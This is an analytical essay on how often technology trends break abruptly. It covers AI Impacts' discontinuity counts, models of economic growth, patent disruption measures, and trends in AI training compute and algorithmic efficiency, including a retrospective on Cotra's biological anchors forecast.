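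The practical compromise is to add a branch only when it would change a decision, and to publish each branch separately with its probability. Anyone who thinks 20% is too high for the fork in the running example can then replace it with 5%, which lowers the mean from 230-fold to 82-fold and leaves the median at 32-fold.

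## How often technology trends have broken abruptly

A forecaster who assigns a probability to a branch needs some idea of how often trends have broken before. Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts don't give a count, because past breaks only widen their error bars. The most extensive count is the *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) by AI Impacts, which studies how AI might develop. Its researchers wanted to know whether AI was likely to leap ahead suddenly, so they looked for sudden leaps in ships, bridges, explosives and other technologies.

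*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports results for 37 trends (the project's own tables list 38). Ten events each brought more than 100 years' worth of earlier progress at once, in a trend clear enough for the jump to stand out. AI Impacts calls these large, robust discontinuities. Five more were robust but moderate, worth between 10 and 100 years of earlier progress. Another 48 events put some measure at least ten years ahead of the researchers' best guess, but the earlier data were too short, patchy or noisy for the jump to be clearly remarkable.

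The researchers started with about 90 suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly. Some came from readers, who could earn a bounty, and some from searching Google Images for steep graphs. They then looked for measures with usable data, ignoring those that nobody cares about, such as the number of live fish in Times Square. When they published, they had not finished with about 50 of the suggestions.

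### Turning a jump into years

AI Impacts converts each jump into years of earlier progress. For a measure that has been rising in a straight line,

discontinuity = (new record − old record) / past yearly gain − years since the old record

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a measure that stood at 600 five years ago, had been gaining 2 a year, and now reaches 800. The gain of 200 would have taken 100 years at the old pace. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. If the past growth was exponential, the same calculation applies to the logarithms of the records.

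The size of a discontinuity depends heavily on the past trend, as the speed of Atlantic crossings shows. In 1909 the fastest ocean liner averaged about 26 knots. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic at 106 knots. AI Impacts puts the discontinuity at 351 years, which implies that the record had been rising by about 0.22 knots a year. At that rate, the extra 80 knots would have taken roughly 360 years, but the increase came only ten years after the previous record.

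But the liners had been improving faster towards the end. The steamship *Oregon* held the record in 1884 with 18.6 knots, so between 1884 and 1909 the gain was about 0.3 knots a year, or 1.4%. The same flight then gives quite different results:

| Past trend | Discontinuity in 1919 |
|---|---|
| AI Impacts' choice | 351 years |
| Straight line from 1884 to 1909 | about 260 years |
| Constant percentage growth from 1884 to 1909 | about 94 years |

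On the last of these trends, the flight would fall just short of the 100 years required for a "large" discontinuity. It would still be a striking jump, but the list would have nine entries instead of ten.

### The ten large breaks

| Event | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
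| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge spans | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
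| Intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Warmest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Several of these breaks had more to do with people's goals than with new abilities. As far as Grace can tell, the *Great Eastern* existed because the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel thought it would be a good idea. It weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, never filled its holds, and lost money for years. The German army wanted the Paris Gun to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away, and the 25-mile altitude its shells could reach was a by-product. Such a gun may have been possible long before anyone thought it worth building.

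The discovery of high-temperature superconductors is closer to what most people mean by a breakthrough. Physicists thought the accepted theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin, and the record had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year. In 1986 two researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at about that temperature, and a related material passed 90 kelvin the next year.

Many famous inventions are missing from the list. The researchers found no discontinuity of ten years or more in telecommunications bandwidth, the energy of particle accelerators, or American deaths from syphilis after penicillin arrived. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793, which many histories treat as a revolution, put cotton ginned per worker 10 to 25 years ahead of the earlier trend, and the data behind that estimate are doubtful.

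### How the choice of measure creates or removes a break

The first Atlantic cable, in 1858, took 16 hours to carry a 98-word message. A ship took more than a week, so the cable was far faster for short messages. But at that speed, a text of about 1,400 words would have taken nine or ten days to send, and a ship could have delivered it as quickly. A plot of the time needed to send a long report across the ocean would therefore show no break in 1858.

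The shape of the past curve matters as much. The size of Royal Navy ships, which AI Impacts used as a stand-in for ships in general, grew roughly along a hyperbola, a curve that keeps steepening and reaches infinity at a fixed date. Measured against a hyperbola, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early instead of about 400. But a curve that makes a past jump look small can still forecast very badly. This one implied ships of unlimited size by the late 1860s, while by many measures nobody built a larger ship than the *Great Eastern* for 40 years.

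A shift to a faster trend can also look like a jump. If records come ten years apart and progress becomes ten times faster just after one of them, the next record will contain 100 years of progress at the old rate. The formula then gives a discontinuity of 90 years, though the measure never jumped. AI Impacts' rules make this more likely, because its researchers recognised a faster trend only after two surprising records in a row.

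This complicates Grace's finding that 15 of the 38 trends changed pace fairly sharply at some point, and that in 14 of those a change coincided with a discontinuity. She suggests that a forecaster who sees a jump should expect more fast progress, though she calls this a quick observation that needs checking. Part of the coincidence may come from the arithmetic. But the changes of pace were often huge. Airspeed records rose by 16 miles an hour each year before a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, broke the record in 1956, and by 129 miles an hour each year afterwards.

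Records from before 1800 are so poor that they can make a trend appear to break when it didn't. Two obscure cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, look like discontinuities of more than 1,000 years each, probably because nobody knows what other gins of the time could do. Columbus's second voyage counts as a jump of 1,465 years in crossing speed, mostly because his first was slow. Neither case is on the list of ten, because a researcher left out jumps where they judged the earlier trend unclear. This removes a lot of noise, but another researcher might judge some cases differently. Grace would be surprised if corrections changed the list by more than three entries.

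### What base rate the count supports

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained at least one large, robust discontinuity. AI Impacts treats this as a rough upper bound for similar trends, because its researchers were looking for jumps. The bound is rough because they studied some trends for only part of their history. The trends also overlap. For example, four of the ten events come from three measures of speed across the Atlantic.

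A yearly rate is more useful for forecasting than the share of trends that had a discontinuity. The average trend had 0.001 large, robust discontinuities a year (0.1%), which gives a chance of about 1% over ten years and 2% over twenty. That average gives short and long records equal weight. Dividing the total number of discontinuities by the total years in all the records gives a rate of about 0.02% a year, a fifth as high, largely because some records begin with thousands of badly documented years.

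Even the higher rate, 0.1% a year, doesn't conflict with the record of unit costs, because breaks that rare could easily be missing from a sample the size of Farmer and Lafond's.

Breaks were also far more common in some kinds of measure than in others. AI Impacts separates "features", such as the size of a ship, from measures closer to what a technology is for, such as the amount of cotton a worker can gin in a day:

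| Kind of measure | Trends | Discontinuities of 10 years or more | Of which 100 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature of a product | 16 | 73 | 32 |
| Technical feature | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Performance of a product | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| All others | 8 | 5 | 4 |

These counts include jumps that were not robust, and six performance trends are too few to rule out large jumps in performance. But the pattern makes sense, because engineers have usually already made the available improvements to measures that many buyers care about, whereas one rich enthusiast can build an extremely large ship. Forecasters should probably treat 1% per decade as a ceiling on the chance of a jump worth a century of progress in a cost or performance measure, but they should use a higher figure for the height of the tallest building.

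The count is less informative about smaller jumps, because identifying them depends more on judging the past trend. Changes of slope matter more for long-range forecasts, and they appeared in 15 of the 38 trends.

### The bomb and the aeroplane

Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for anyone who expects smooth progress, because the jump is large on any reasonable trend curve. Over about 1,000 years, explosives improved from roughly half to twice the power of TNT, weight for weight. The Nagasaki bomb was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Based on these rounded figures, that jump would have taken about 5,600 years of exponential growth at the earlier rate, or about 3 million years of linear growth. AI Impacts' fuller data give about 7,000 years.

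AI Impacts found no clear progress in explosive power per dollar when nuclear weapons arrived, though it calls the evidence weak. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, and its three explosions in 1945 released about as much energy as 60,000 tons of TNT. That is nearly $400,000 per ton, far more than TNT cost. The result depends on assigning the project's full cost to those three bombs, even though later bombs could use the same factories.

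The right measure depends on the question. A general who wanted to destroy many cities on a fixed budget would have cared about cost, at least at first. One who wanted a single aircraft to be able to destroy a city would have cared about weight, and no amount of money could have bought that ability in 1944. The choice of measure is also easy to abuse, because with enough measures to pick from, both defenders and critics of the idea that progress is smooth can nearly always find one on which a breakthrough seems to support their view.

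Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers who have long argued about how suddenly advanced AI will arrive, draw opposite lessons from such cases. Christiano argues that making something valuable usually takes a lot of work, and that where the rewards are large, many people are already doing that work. New things therefore tend to appear first in crude versions that have little effect on the world. By the time they matter, an industry has been improving them for years, and its progress is fairly steady. The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane fits this account well. It was nearly useless, which is one reason so few people had bothered to compete with them.

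Yudkowsky agrees that inventions often take a lot of work, but he denies that they always require a whole industry. He thinks a few dozen good researchers are sometimes enough. He also denies that earlier, slightly worse versions must already have captured most of the benefit. In his view, arguments for gradual progress sound reasonable but have a poor record of predicting what happens.

Grace's figures for flight partly support each side. The Wright Flyer's top speed was about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships, and using its average speed instead would probably have erased that lead. The first version was as crude as Christiano would expect. But it couldn't fly 1,600 miles, so it never entered the Atlantic record. Aircraft improved for 16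 years without affecting the record, and when their range became long enough, the record reflected all of that progress in one day.

A crude first version of a technology makes progress on a measure more gradual only if it can compete on that measure. If the technology must first pass a threshold, such as having enough range to cross an ocean, its gradual progress up to that point appears as a sudden jump in the measure. These jumps are the easiest to foresee. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it must travel at thousands of knots to cross the Atlantic. Grace points out that anyone who followed the speed of rockets in the 1950s could have predicted that military payloads would suddenly cross the ocean much faster.

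The bomb had a threshold too, because a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material. But there was no decades-long trend in small nuclear explosions to follow. Scientists discovered fission only in 1938, and governments spent heavily to turn it into a weapon within seven years. Rick Korzekwa, who worked on AI Impacts' investigation, thinks wartime urgency and scarce material forced engineers to skip the useless prototype they would otherwise have built. He contrasts this with the laser, whose basic advantage over other light sources was at least as great. Early lasers were cheap to build and improve, so the first one didn't need to be useful.

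If Korzekwa is right, the bomb is an exception with identifiable causes, and a forecaster can check whether a new technology shares them. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, has proposed a similar approach. If one technology in 20 made a sudden leap, he would start with a 5% chance that the next one will, and raise it if he learned that the technology used entirely new physics. Yudkowsky's side replies that such details, once known, should replace the base rate almost completely, since physics determines how much energy a nucleus releases, regardless of how bridges have progressed. That is surely correct for a bomb. The disagreement about AI is mostly over whether reaching human-level intelligence is more like discovering fission or building a longer bridge.

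### One curve or several in economic growth

Economists disagree about whether world economic output, the longest trend that anyone has tried to fit, contains any breaks. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson fitted it with three periods of steady exponential growth. In one version, output doubled about every 224,000 years while people lived by hunting, and every 909 years once they farmed. In the industrial period, the doubling time on the fitted curve falls towards a limit of 6.3 years, equivalent to nearly 12% growth a year, which the world has never sustained.

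Hanson's history has two forks, each of which made growth more than 100 times faster. He tentatively concluded that another might come within a century and shorten doubling times from years to days, though two transitions are little evidence for such a forecast.

Michael Kremer fitted a single curve instead. His *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) starts from the idea that more people have more ideas, and that for most of history better technology allowed the population to grow. In the simplest version, the growth *rate* is proportional to population P:

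dP/dt = k × P²

which gives

P(t) = 1/(k × (T − t))

where k is a constant and T is a fixed date. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If one takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500 and the next 250, so infinitely many doublings fit into 2,000 years. On this view the Industrial Revolution needs no special break, because it is merely where an accelerating curve became steep.

Kremer also looked at regions that rising seas had cut off from one another after the last ice age. By about 1500, the larger regions had more advanced technology, with Eurasia and Africa ahead of the Americas, the Americas ahead of Australia, and Australia ahead of Tasmania. This supports the mechanism, but with so few regions, differences in crops and animals could also explain the order.

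Population did not reach infinity. Its growth rate peaked at around 2% a year in the 1960s and has since fallen by more than half. Kremer's fuller model allows for this slowdown, because in it people choose to have fewer children as they get richer. David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) returned to the accelerating curve for world output since 10,000 BC and added random shocks. His median date for infinite output was 2047. He read this as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than ordinary growth models suggest, not as a literal forecast. Like the ships' hyperbola, his curve fits past accelerations into one smooth trend, but that trend must eventually break because output can't become infinite.

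Ben Garfinkel argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that the early data are too unreliable to decide between these accounts. Figures for world output before modern times rest largely on rough guesses about population. Hanson's farming period implies growth of about 0.08% a year. If an estimate of output is 30% too low at one end of a 500-year interval, the calculated growth rate is off by about 0.07 percentage points, which is nearly as large as the growth rate itself. Nobody can tell from such figures whether growth between 5000 BC and 1500 was steady or slowly accelerating.

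The later data don't establish the single curve either. An economy that grew slowly for millennia and then switched to a faster rate would also show faster growth when it was larger, because the fast period came last. Researchers agree that growth became much faster after about 1700, but they disagree about whether that was a fork. The answer matters mainly to people who want to extrapolate the pattern to the next fork.

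### Looking for breaks in patents

Patents offer a far larger sample than the history of ships and bridges. Most attempts to find breaks in them use the CD index, which Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith introduced in 2017. (The letters stand for consolidation and disruption.) It rests on the idea that if an invention makes earlier ones obsolete, later inventors will cite it and stop citing its predecessors. The index is

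CD = (N_F − N_C) / (N_F + N_C + N_P)

where N_F counts later patents that cite only the invention, N_C those that cite both it and a predecessor, and N_P those that cite only its predecessors. If the three counts are 8, 2 and 30, the index is 6/40, or 0.15. It runs from −1 for an invention that reinforces earlier work to 1 for one that completely replaces it.

However, a patent can score 1, the maximum, even if it has hardly been cited. Ashouri and colleagues examined 4.7 million American patents from 1982 to 2015 and found that 53% of those with the maximum score had received a single citation within five years. Far more patents scored exactly 1 than scored slightly less, which is implausible if the index measures how radical an invention is.

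Their own measure therefore requires more than disruption. They rank each patent against others in its industry on citations received in five years, novelty (new combinations of keywords in its text) and disruption (the CD index). The lowest of the three ranks is in effect the patent's score. The patent behind Google's PageRank search algorithm, for example, ranks above 98% of its peers on citations, 93% on novelty and 89% on disruption, so it scores 0.89. The patent for an early Kodak digital camera scores only 0.65, because later patents kept citing the technology that came before it.

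The score has some predictive value. Among patents granted before 1991, those with the highest scores received the most citations after the first five years, and the score does not use those later citations. But it can't supply a base rate for breaks, because the number of patents scoring 0.90 or more (10,804, about 0.2%) mostly reflects the cut-off. If the three ranks were unrelated, as they nearly are, about 0.1% of patents would reach the top tenth on all three by chance.

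Changes in disruptiveness over time are also hard to measure. In 2023 Michael Park and colleagues reported that papers and patents had become steadily less disruptive, and the share of patents that score highly on Ashouri and colleagues' measure has fallen too. Ashouri and colleagues don't draw strong conclusions from this, because other researchers have attributed the decline partly to changes in patent law and to how the data record older citations. *Towards Measuring Disruptive Innovation Across Countries* (2026) finds that American patents appear less disruptive than those from other leading countries in Europe and East Asia, and traces distortions in such comparisons to the standard way of calculating the disruption index.

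*The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) rejects the whole approach for scientific papers. It argues that citation habits vary with discipline, language and date, that scientists often cite to persuade, and that averaging over millions of papers doesn't remove these problems. Ashouri and colleagues' text-based measure of novelty answers part of this objection, but two of their three ranks still come from citations. Their method also needs five years of citations to score a patent, so it can identify a paradigm shift only after other inventors have begun to follow it.

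## What compute data add to a trend in AI

AI forecasters can track training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Unlike patent citations, it usually changes before the results do. Forecasters count it in FLOP (floating-point operations), each of which is one addition or multiplication.

A trend in test scores describes results without explaining them. Compute supplies a mechanism, because models have tended to improve as developers trained them with more of it. Anyone who doubts that the trend will last can then ask who will provide the chips, the electricity and the money, and check the answers against one another. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a page of statistics updated in November 2026, training costs grow 3.5-fold a year and the computing power that a dollar buys grows 1.49-fold. Together these imply 5.2-fold growth in training compute,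 close to the fivefold growth that Epoch AI estimates from the models. (The agreement is less impressive than it looks, since estimates of cost and compute probably rely on some of the same information about chips.)

The largest data centres take about two years to build, so forecasters can already see much of the capacity of 2028 under construction. In November 2026 the largest known site was Colossus 2 in Memphis, which had the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. The record for the largest site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, but posts from Epoch AI, reproduced in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, predicted that no site would be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, after which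 the record would return to its trend. A forecaster who only extended the trend line would have missed the predicted pause.

### How analysts estimate training compute

If a developer publishes the size of a model and of its training data, the calculation takes one line:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts), and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For each token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of six. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

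The other method uses hardware data. It multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the chips' maximum speed, and their utilisation, which is the share of that maximum they actually achieve. Guidelines for the European Union's AI Act set out this method, and *Thomson* (2026), a report on a family of language models, uses it. At full speed, the chips that trained the largest Thomson model would have performed 7.12 × 10²³ operations, but chips spend some of their time waiting for data and for each other. At 30% utilisation the total would be 2.1 × 10²³, and at 50% it would be 3.6 × 10²³. The developers measured utilisation while training a smaller model and applied the results to the large one. They also ran a second model on separate machines to grade the small model's answers during training, and it isn't obvious whether that work should count.

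Companies that sell the most advanced models rarely publish any of these numbers, so outsiders have to estimate them, but outsiders can still catch large errors. Epoch AI puts Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. xAI's Colossus 1 site had the computing power of about 200,000 H100s from February of that year, each with a maximum speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% utilisation, the whole site would have needed about ten weeks to train the model, which is plausible. If the estimate were ten times as high, training would have taken two years.

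An error of a factor of two or three in the compute estimate for one model has little effect on the trend. When compute grows fivefold a year, a threefold error equals only eight months of growth.

### The change of slope around 2010

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected estimates for 123 notable systems, the earliest from 1952, and fitted straight lines to the logarithms:

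| Period | Systems | Doubling time | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010 | 19 | 21 months | 17 to 29 months |
| 2010 to 2022, ordinary systems | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3 to 9.0 months |
| Late 2015 to 2022, very large systems | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7 to 17.1 months |

Extending the first line from 2010 to 2022 would have given roughly 100-fold growth in compute. On the second line, compute grew about 40 million-fold. Sevilla and colleagues found that the slope changed without a visible jump at the start of the new era, and their results barely change if that era begins in 2012 instead of 2010.

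Before 2010 compute grew about as fast as Moore's law, as it would if researchers had kept their budgets steady and bought better chips. Afterwards budgets grew too, because extra computing had begun to improve the results of deep learning (training neural networks with many layers). The break in the trend is clear in the compute data, but nothing in the data from before 2010 would have predicted it.

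The third line is less certain. It starts with AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, and covers systems that used 10 to 100 times as much compute as others of their time. The researchers first chose these systems by intuition and only later found a statistical rule to justify the choice. They acknowledge that other readings of the data are possible.

Even an input that can be counted needs a long record to give a reliable trend, and shorter records of compute had led to very different conclusions. In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI used 15 systems to estimate a doubling time of 3.4 months. Three years later, Alex Lyzhov estimated it at more than two years for 2018 to 2020, because GPT-3 had used only 1.5 times as much compute as the largest system of 2017.

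### Growth since 2020, and a gap in the record

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of four- to sixfold. As a rough check, compute grew about 4.3-fold a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4. Epoch AI identifies xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It projected that there would be about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

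OpenAI's models departed from their earlier trend in training compute with GPT-5. According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, earlier GPT generations had each used about 100 times as much compute as the one before, and GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to keep up. It very likely used less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to OpenAI's decision to take a smaller model and expand its post-training, the stage that follows the initial training on text and includes reinforcement learning.

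In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, by then a year old, as the largest known training run. The fivefold trend puts the largest run at that date at about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but nobody outside the AI companies can confirm that any run was that large. The projection of 30 models has the same limitation, since it covers only models whose compute outsiders can estimate.

Chip sales are easier to follow than training runs. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that global capacity passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, though that count also depends on financial reports and analysts' estimates. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant.

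### How long compute can keep growing

Training runs have therefore been growing faster than the supply of chips. If the largest run kept growing fivefold a year while capacity grew 2.5-fold, its share of the world's AI computing capacity would double every year. A share that started at 2% would reach 100% in less than six years.

Epoch AI notes that the leading laboratories don't use most of the world's AI compute, so for a while they can increase their compute faster than chip production grows by taking a larger share. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Once such companies use most of the supply, their compute can grow only as fast as chip production.

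Developers have also been training for longer. Epoch AI estimates that the length of runs has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It also estimates that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. On current trends, runs will reach that length around 2027. If nothing replaced this source of growth, growth in training compute would slow from fivefold a year to about 3.6-fold.

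Building plans allow a rough test of the trend:

1. Fivefold annual growth from Grok 4 leads to about 9 × 10²⁸ FLOP by October 2028.
2. Hyperion, with 3.7 million H100-equivalents running at 40% utilisation for nine months from January 2028, could perform about 3.5 × 10²⁸ operations by then.

Even all of the largest planned site would thus fall short by a factor of almost three. Developers could train across several sites, or use less precise arithmetic, which chips do faster. But building the next large data centre is no longer enough by itself to continue the trend.

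Money may run out sooner. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI puts AI capital spending at almost $1 trillion a year. If that had to grow 3.5-fold a year, as training costs have, it would reach $12 trillion in two years, about a tenth of the world economy. All this makes a slowdown much easier to foresee than the acceleration of 2010 was, though it doesn't show when a slowdown would come.

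### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, built a model that uses compute to forecast when people might develop transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

One is the compute that training such a system would require with the methods of 2020. Nobody knew this figure, so Cotra based several guesses on biology, which she called "anchors". According to a review by Epoch AI, they range from about 10²⁴ FLOP, the computation in a human brain over a lifetime, to as much as 10⁵² FLOP, all the computation that evolution performed in producing human brains. Other anchors assume a model about the size of a brain, and differ in how much processing it must do before it gets feedback on whether it succeeded. Cotra combined the anchors into a weighted mixture.

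The other quantity is the effective compute that a developer could afford in each future year. It grows as companies spend more, as chips get cheaper, and as better algorithms get more out of each operation. If the total grows by a constant factor g each year, the waiting time is

years = log(compute required / compute available) / log(g)

The model's median date for transformative AI was 2052, with a 10% chance that it would arrive by 2031 and a 22% chance that it would not arrive before 2100.

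Cotra also allowed for a fork by separating steady algorithmic progress from the chance of a "breakthrough" that would reduce the difficulty of training from astronomical, or simply impossible, to broadly feasible. Such a breakthrough would not change the yearly growth rate, which she had to estimate separately.

Scott Alexander looks back at the forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He uses a comparison by John Crox, who checked a later version of the model, by Tom Davidson, against figures from Epoch AI:

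| Growth per year | Cotra and Davidson | Epoch AI's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | about 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

(The 2.8 follows from the two figures below it. Crox's numbers include projections as well as data up to 2025, which may be why they show slower growth in physical compute than Epoch AI's fivefold.)

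On a logarithmic scale, about three-quarters of the error came from algorithmic progress. Effective compute growing 3.6-fold a year takes 22 years to increase by 12 orders of magnitude, roughly the distance Alexander has in mind, compared with 12 years at 10.7-fold. (Cotra's median was later because she expected growth to slow.) A tenfold error in the compute requirement shifts the date by less than two years at either rate. The growth rate therefore mattered more than the strange anchors on which critics spent much of their effort.

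Cotra's main source for that rate was Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). It found that matching AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019. The compute needed had halved every 16 months, which means efficiency grew by 68% a year. Cotra lowered this to about 30%. She reasoned that researchers could work directly on a narrow benchmark like image classification, whereas nobody could yet measure progress towards transformative AI.

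There were good reasons to adjust in the other direction. Hernandez and Brown warned that 44-fold might strongly underestimate progress, because their method leaves out what it took to make a capability possible at all. Erdil and Besiroglu later found in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) that the measured pace can vary about tenfold depending on whether the target is easy or hard. Old methods can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so new ones seem to save less. But even the unadjusted 68% would have raised Cotra's growth in effective compute only to about 4.7-fold, less than half the later figure.

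Cotra had said that she spent the least time on this part of the model. Marius Hobbhahn, another AI researcher, criticised her for using single values for such rates instead of distributions. A distribution would have shown how much the forecast depended on this rate and given more probability to early dates.

When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, the predicted date moved to 2030. Alexander notes that this matches current expectations, but those are also predictions. So far the forecast's inputs have been tested, but mostly not its biological guesses about how much compute is required.

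### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that some new paradigm would make the calculation irrelevant. He thought a steady rate of algorithmic progress would not describe such a change, just as no rate of improvement in earlier machines describes the change from having no aeroplanes in 1900 to having them in 1920.

Alexander thinks no such shift had occurred by early 2026. He counts two bends in AI's trends. Training compute rose around 2010, and time horizons began to grow faster in 2024, when companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. He doesn't think the second bend is important enough to support Yudkowsky. But *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) calls the same development a "paradigm shift".

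For a forecast, the size of the switch to reasoning models matters more than whether it is called a new paradigm. By one estimate, the switch was equivalent to a tenfold increase in the compute used for initial training. If effective compute was growing 10.7-fold a year, that equals about one year of progress. Cotra's framework can accommodate a change that large, which counts against Yudkowsky's claim that it couldn't handle a new paradigm. However, researchers could express the gain as a multiple of compute only after the models existed.

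Yudkowsky also argued that powerful AI would probably arrive before Cotra's median whether or not it came from deep learning, because if deep learning would take until the 2050s, people would look for something better and probably find it first. Alexander credits this reasoning and says that deep learning turned out to be the faster route. But he also writes that nobody has yet built an AI that matches people in general, so it is too early to be sure. If deep learning stalls, forecasts will again depend on the probability of a new paradigm, which can't be calculated by counting chips.

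### Why algorithmic progress is the weaker part

Nobody can count algorithmic progress as they count chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the usual method. It assumes that

C = A × T

where C is an index of capability, T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. Researchers measure C and T and then divide one by the other to get A. Economists estimate technological progress in much the same way, as the growth in output that labour and capital don't explain. Any mistake in measuring capability or compute therefore ends up in A, along with everything else the formula leaves out, including better training data.

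This makes even the present position uncertain. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP five years after Cotra's report. To compare that with her anchors, a forecaster must convert it into the FLOP that the methods of 2020 would have needed:

| Algorithmic progress per year | Grok 4 in 2020-equivalent FLOP |
|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 2 × 10²⁷ |
| 3-fold | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| 6-fold | 4 × 10³⁰ |

The physical figure might be wrong by a factor of two or three, but the converted figures differ by a factor of about 2,000, even though all three rates come from serious attempts to estimate the same thing.

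Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, examined 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of its training data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the error in predicting the next token, E is the part of that error that no model can remove, and A, B, α and β are constants (this A is unrelated to the one above). They then assumed that better algorithms make each parameter and each token more effective by a constant percentage each year. Under this assumption, the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. Over nine years, that rate reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 22,000, though they observed no reduction that large in their data.

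The 2025 study by Ho and colleagues combined results from 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. Separating the effect of algorithms from that of compute required knowing how much capability rises with compute when the algorithms stay the same. Only three families of models, all versions of Meta's LLaMA, had enough data for this. The resulting estimates of algorithmic progress were 5-fold, 4-fold and 20-fold a year, depending on the family. The central estimate is 6-fold a year, with a range from 1-fold, which would mean no algorithmic progress, to 50-fold.

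### A few innovations or many

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran experiments instead of fitting a curve to published results. They removed innovations from a small modern language model, separately and together, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. Most innovations saved less than half of the compute. Together, they reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9 relative to the older kind of network described below. Multiplying the separate savings would give a factor of 21.7, so the innovations' effects partly overlapped.

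Two changes, by contrast, saved more compute as the total amount increased. One was the move from LSTMs, networks that read text one token at a time, to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. In the experiments, the transformer reduced the compute needed about 8-fold for an easy target and 29-fold for a harder one. The other was a new rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data. In 2020, OpenAI researchers had recommended putting most of any increase in compute into the model. DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" study found that the model and data should grow equally.

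When extrapolated to 2023 compute budgets, the known innovations together gave a 3,360-fold gain. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for 88% of this gain on a logarithmic scale, and the transformer alone accounted for 72%.

| Study | Compute saved each year | Share from a few innovations | Do gains grow with scale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | about 2.8-fold | Transformer about 20% | Little sign of it |
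| Ho and colleagues (2025) | about 6-fold | No estimate | Assumed not to |
| Gundlach and colleagues | about 2.1-fold | Two changes 88% | Yes, for those two |

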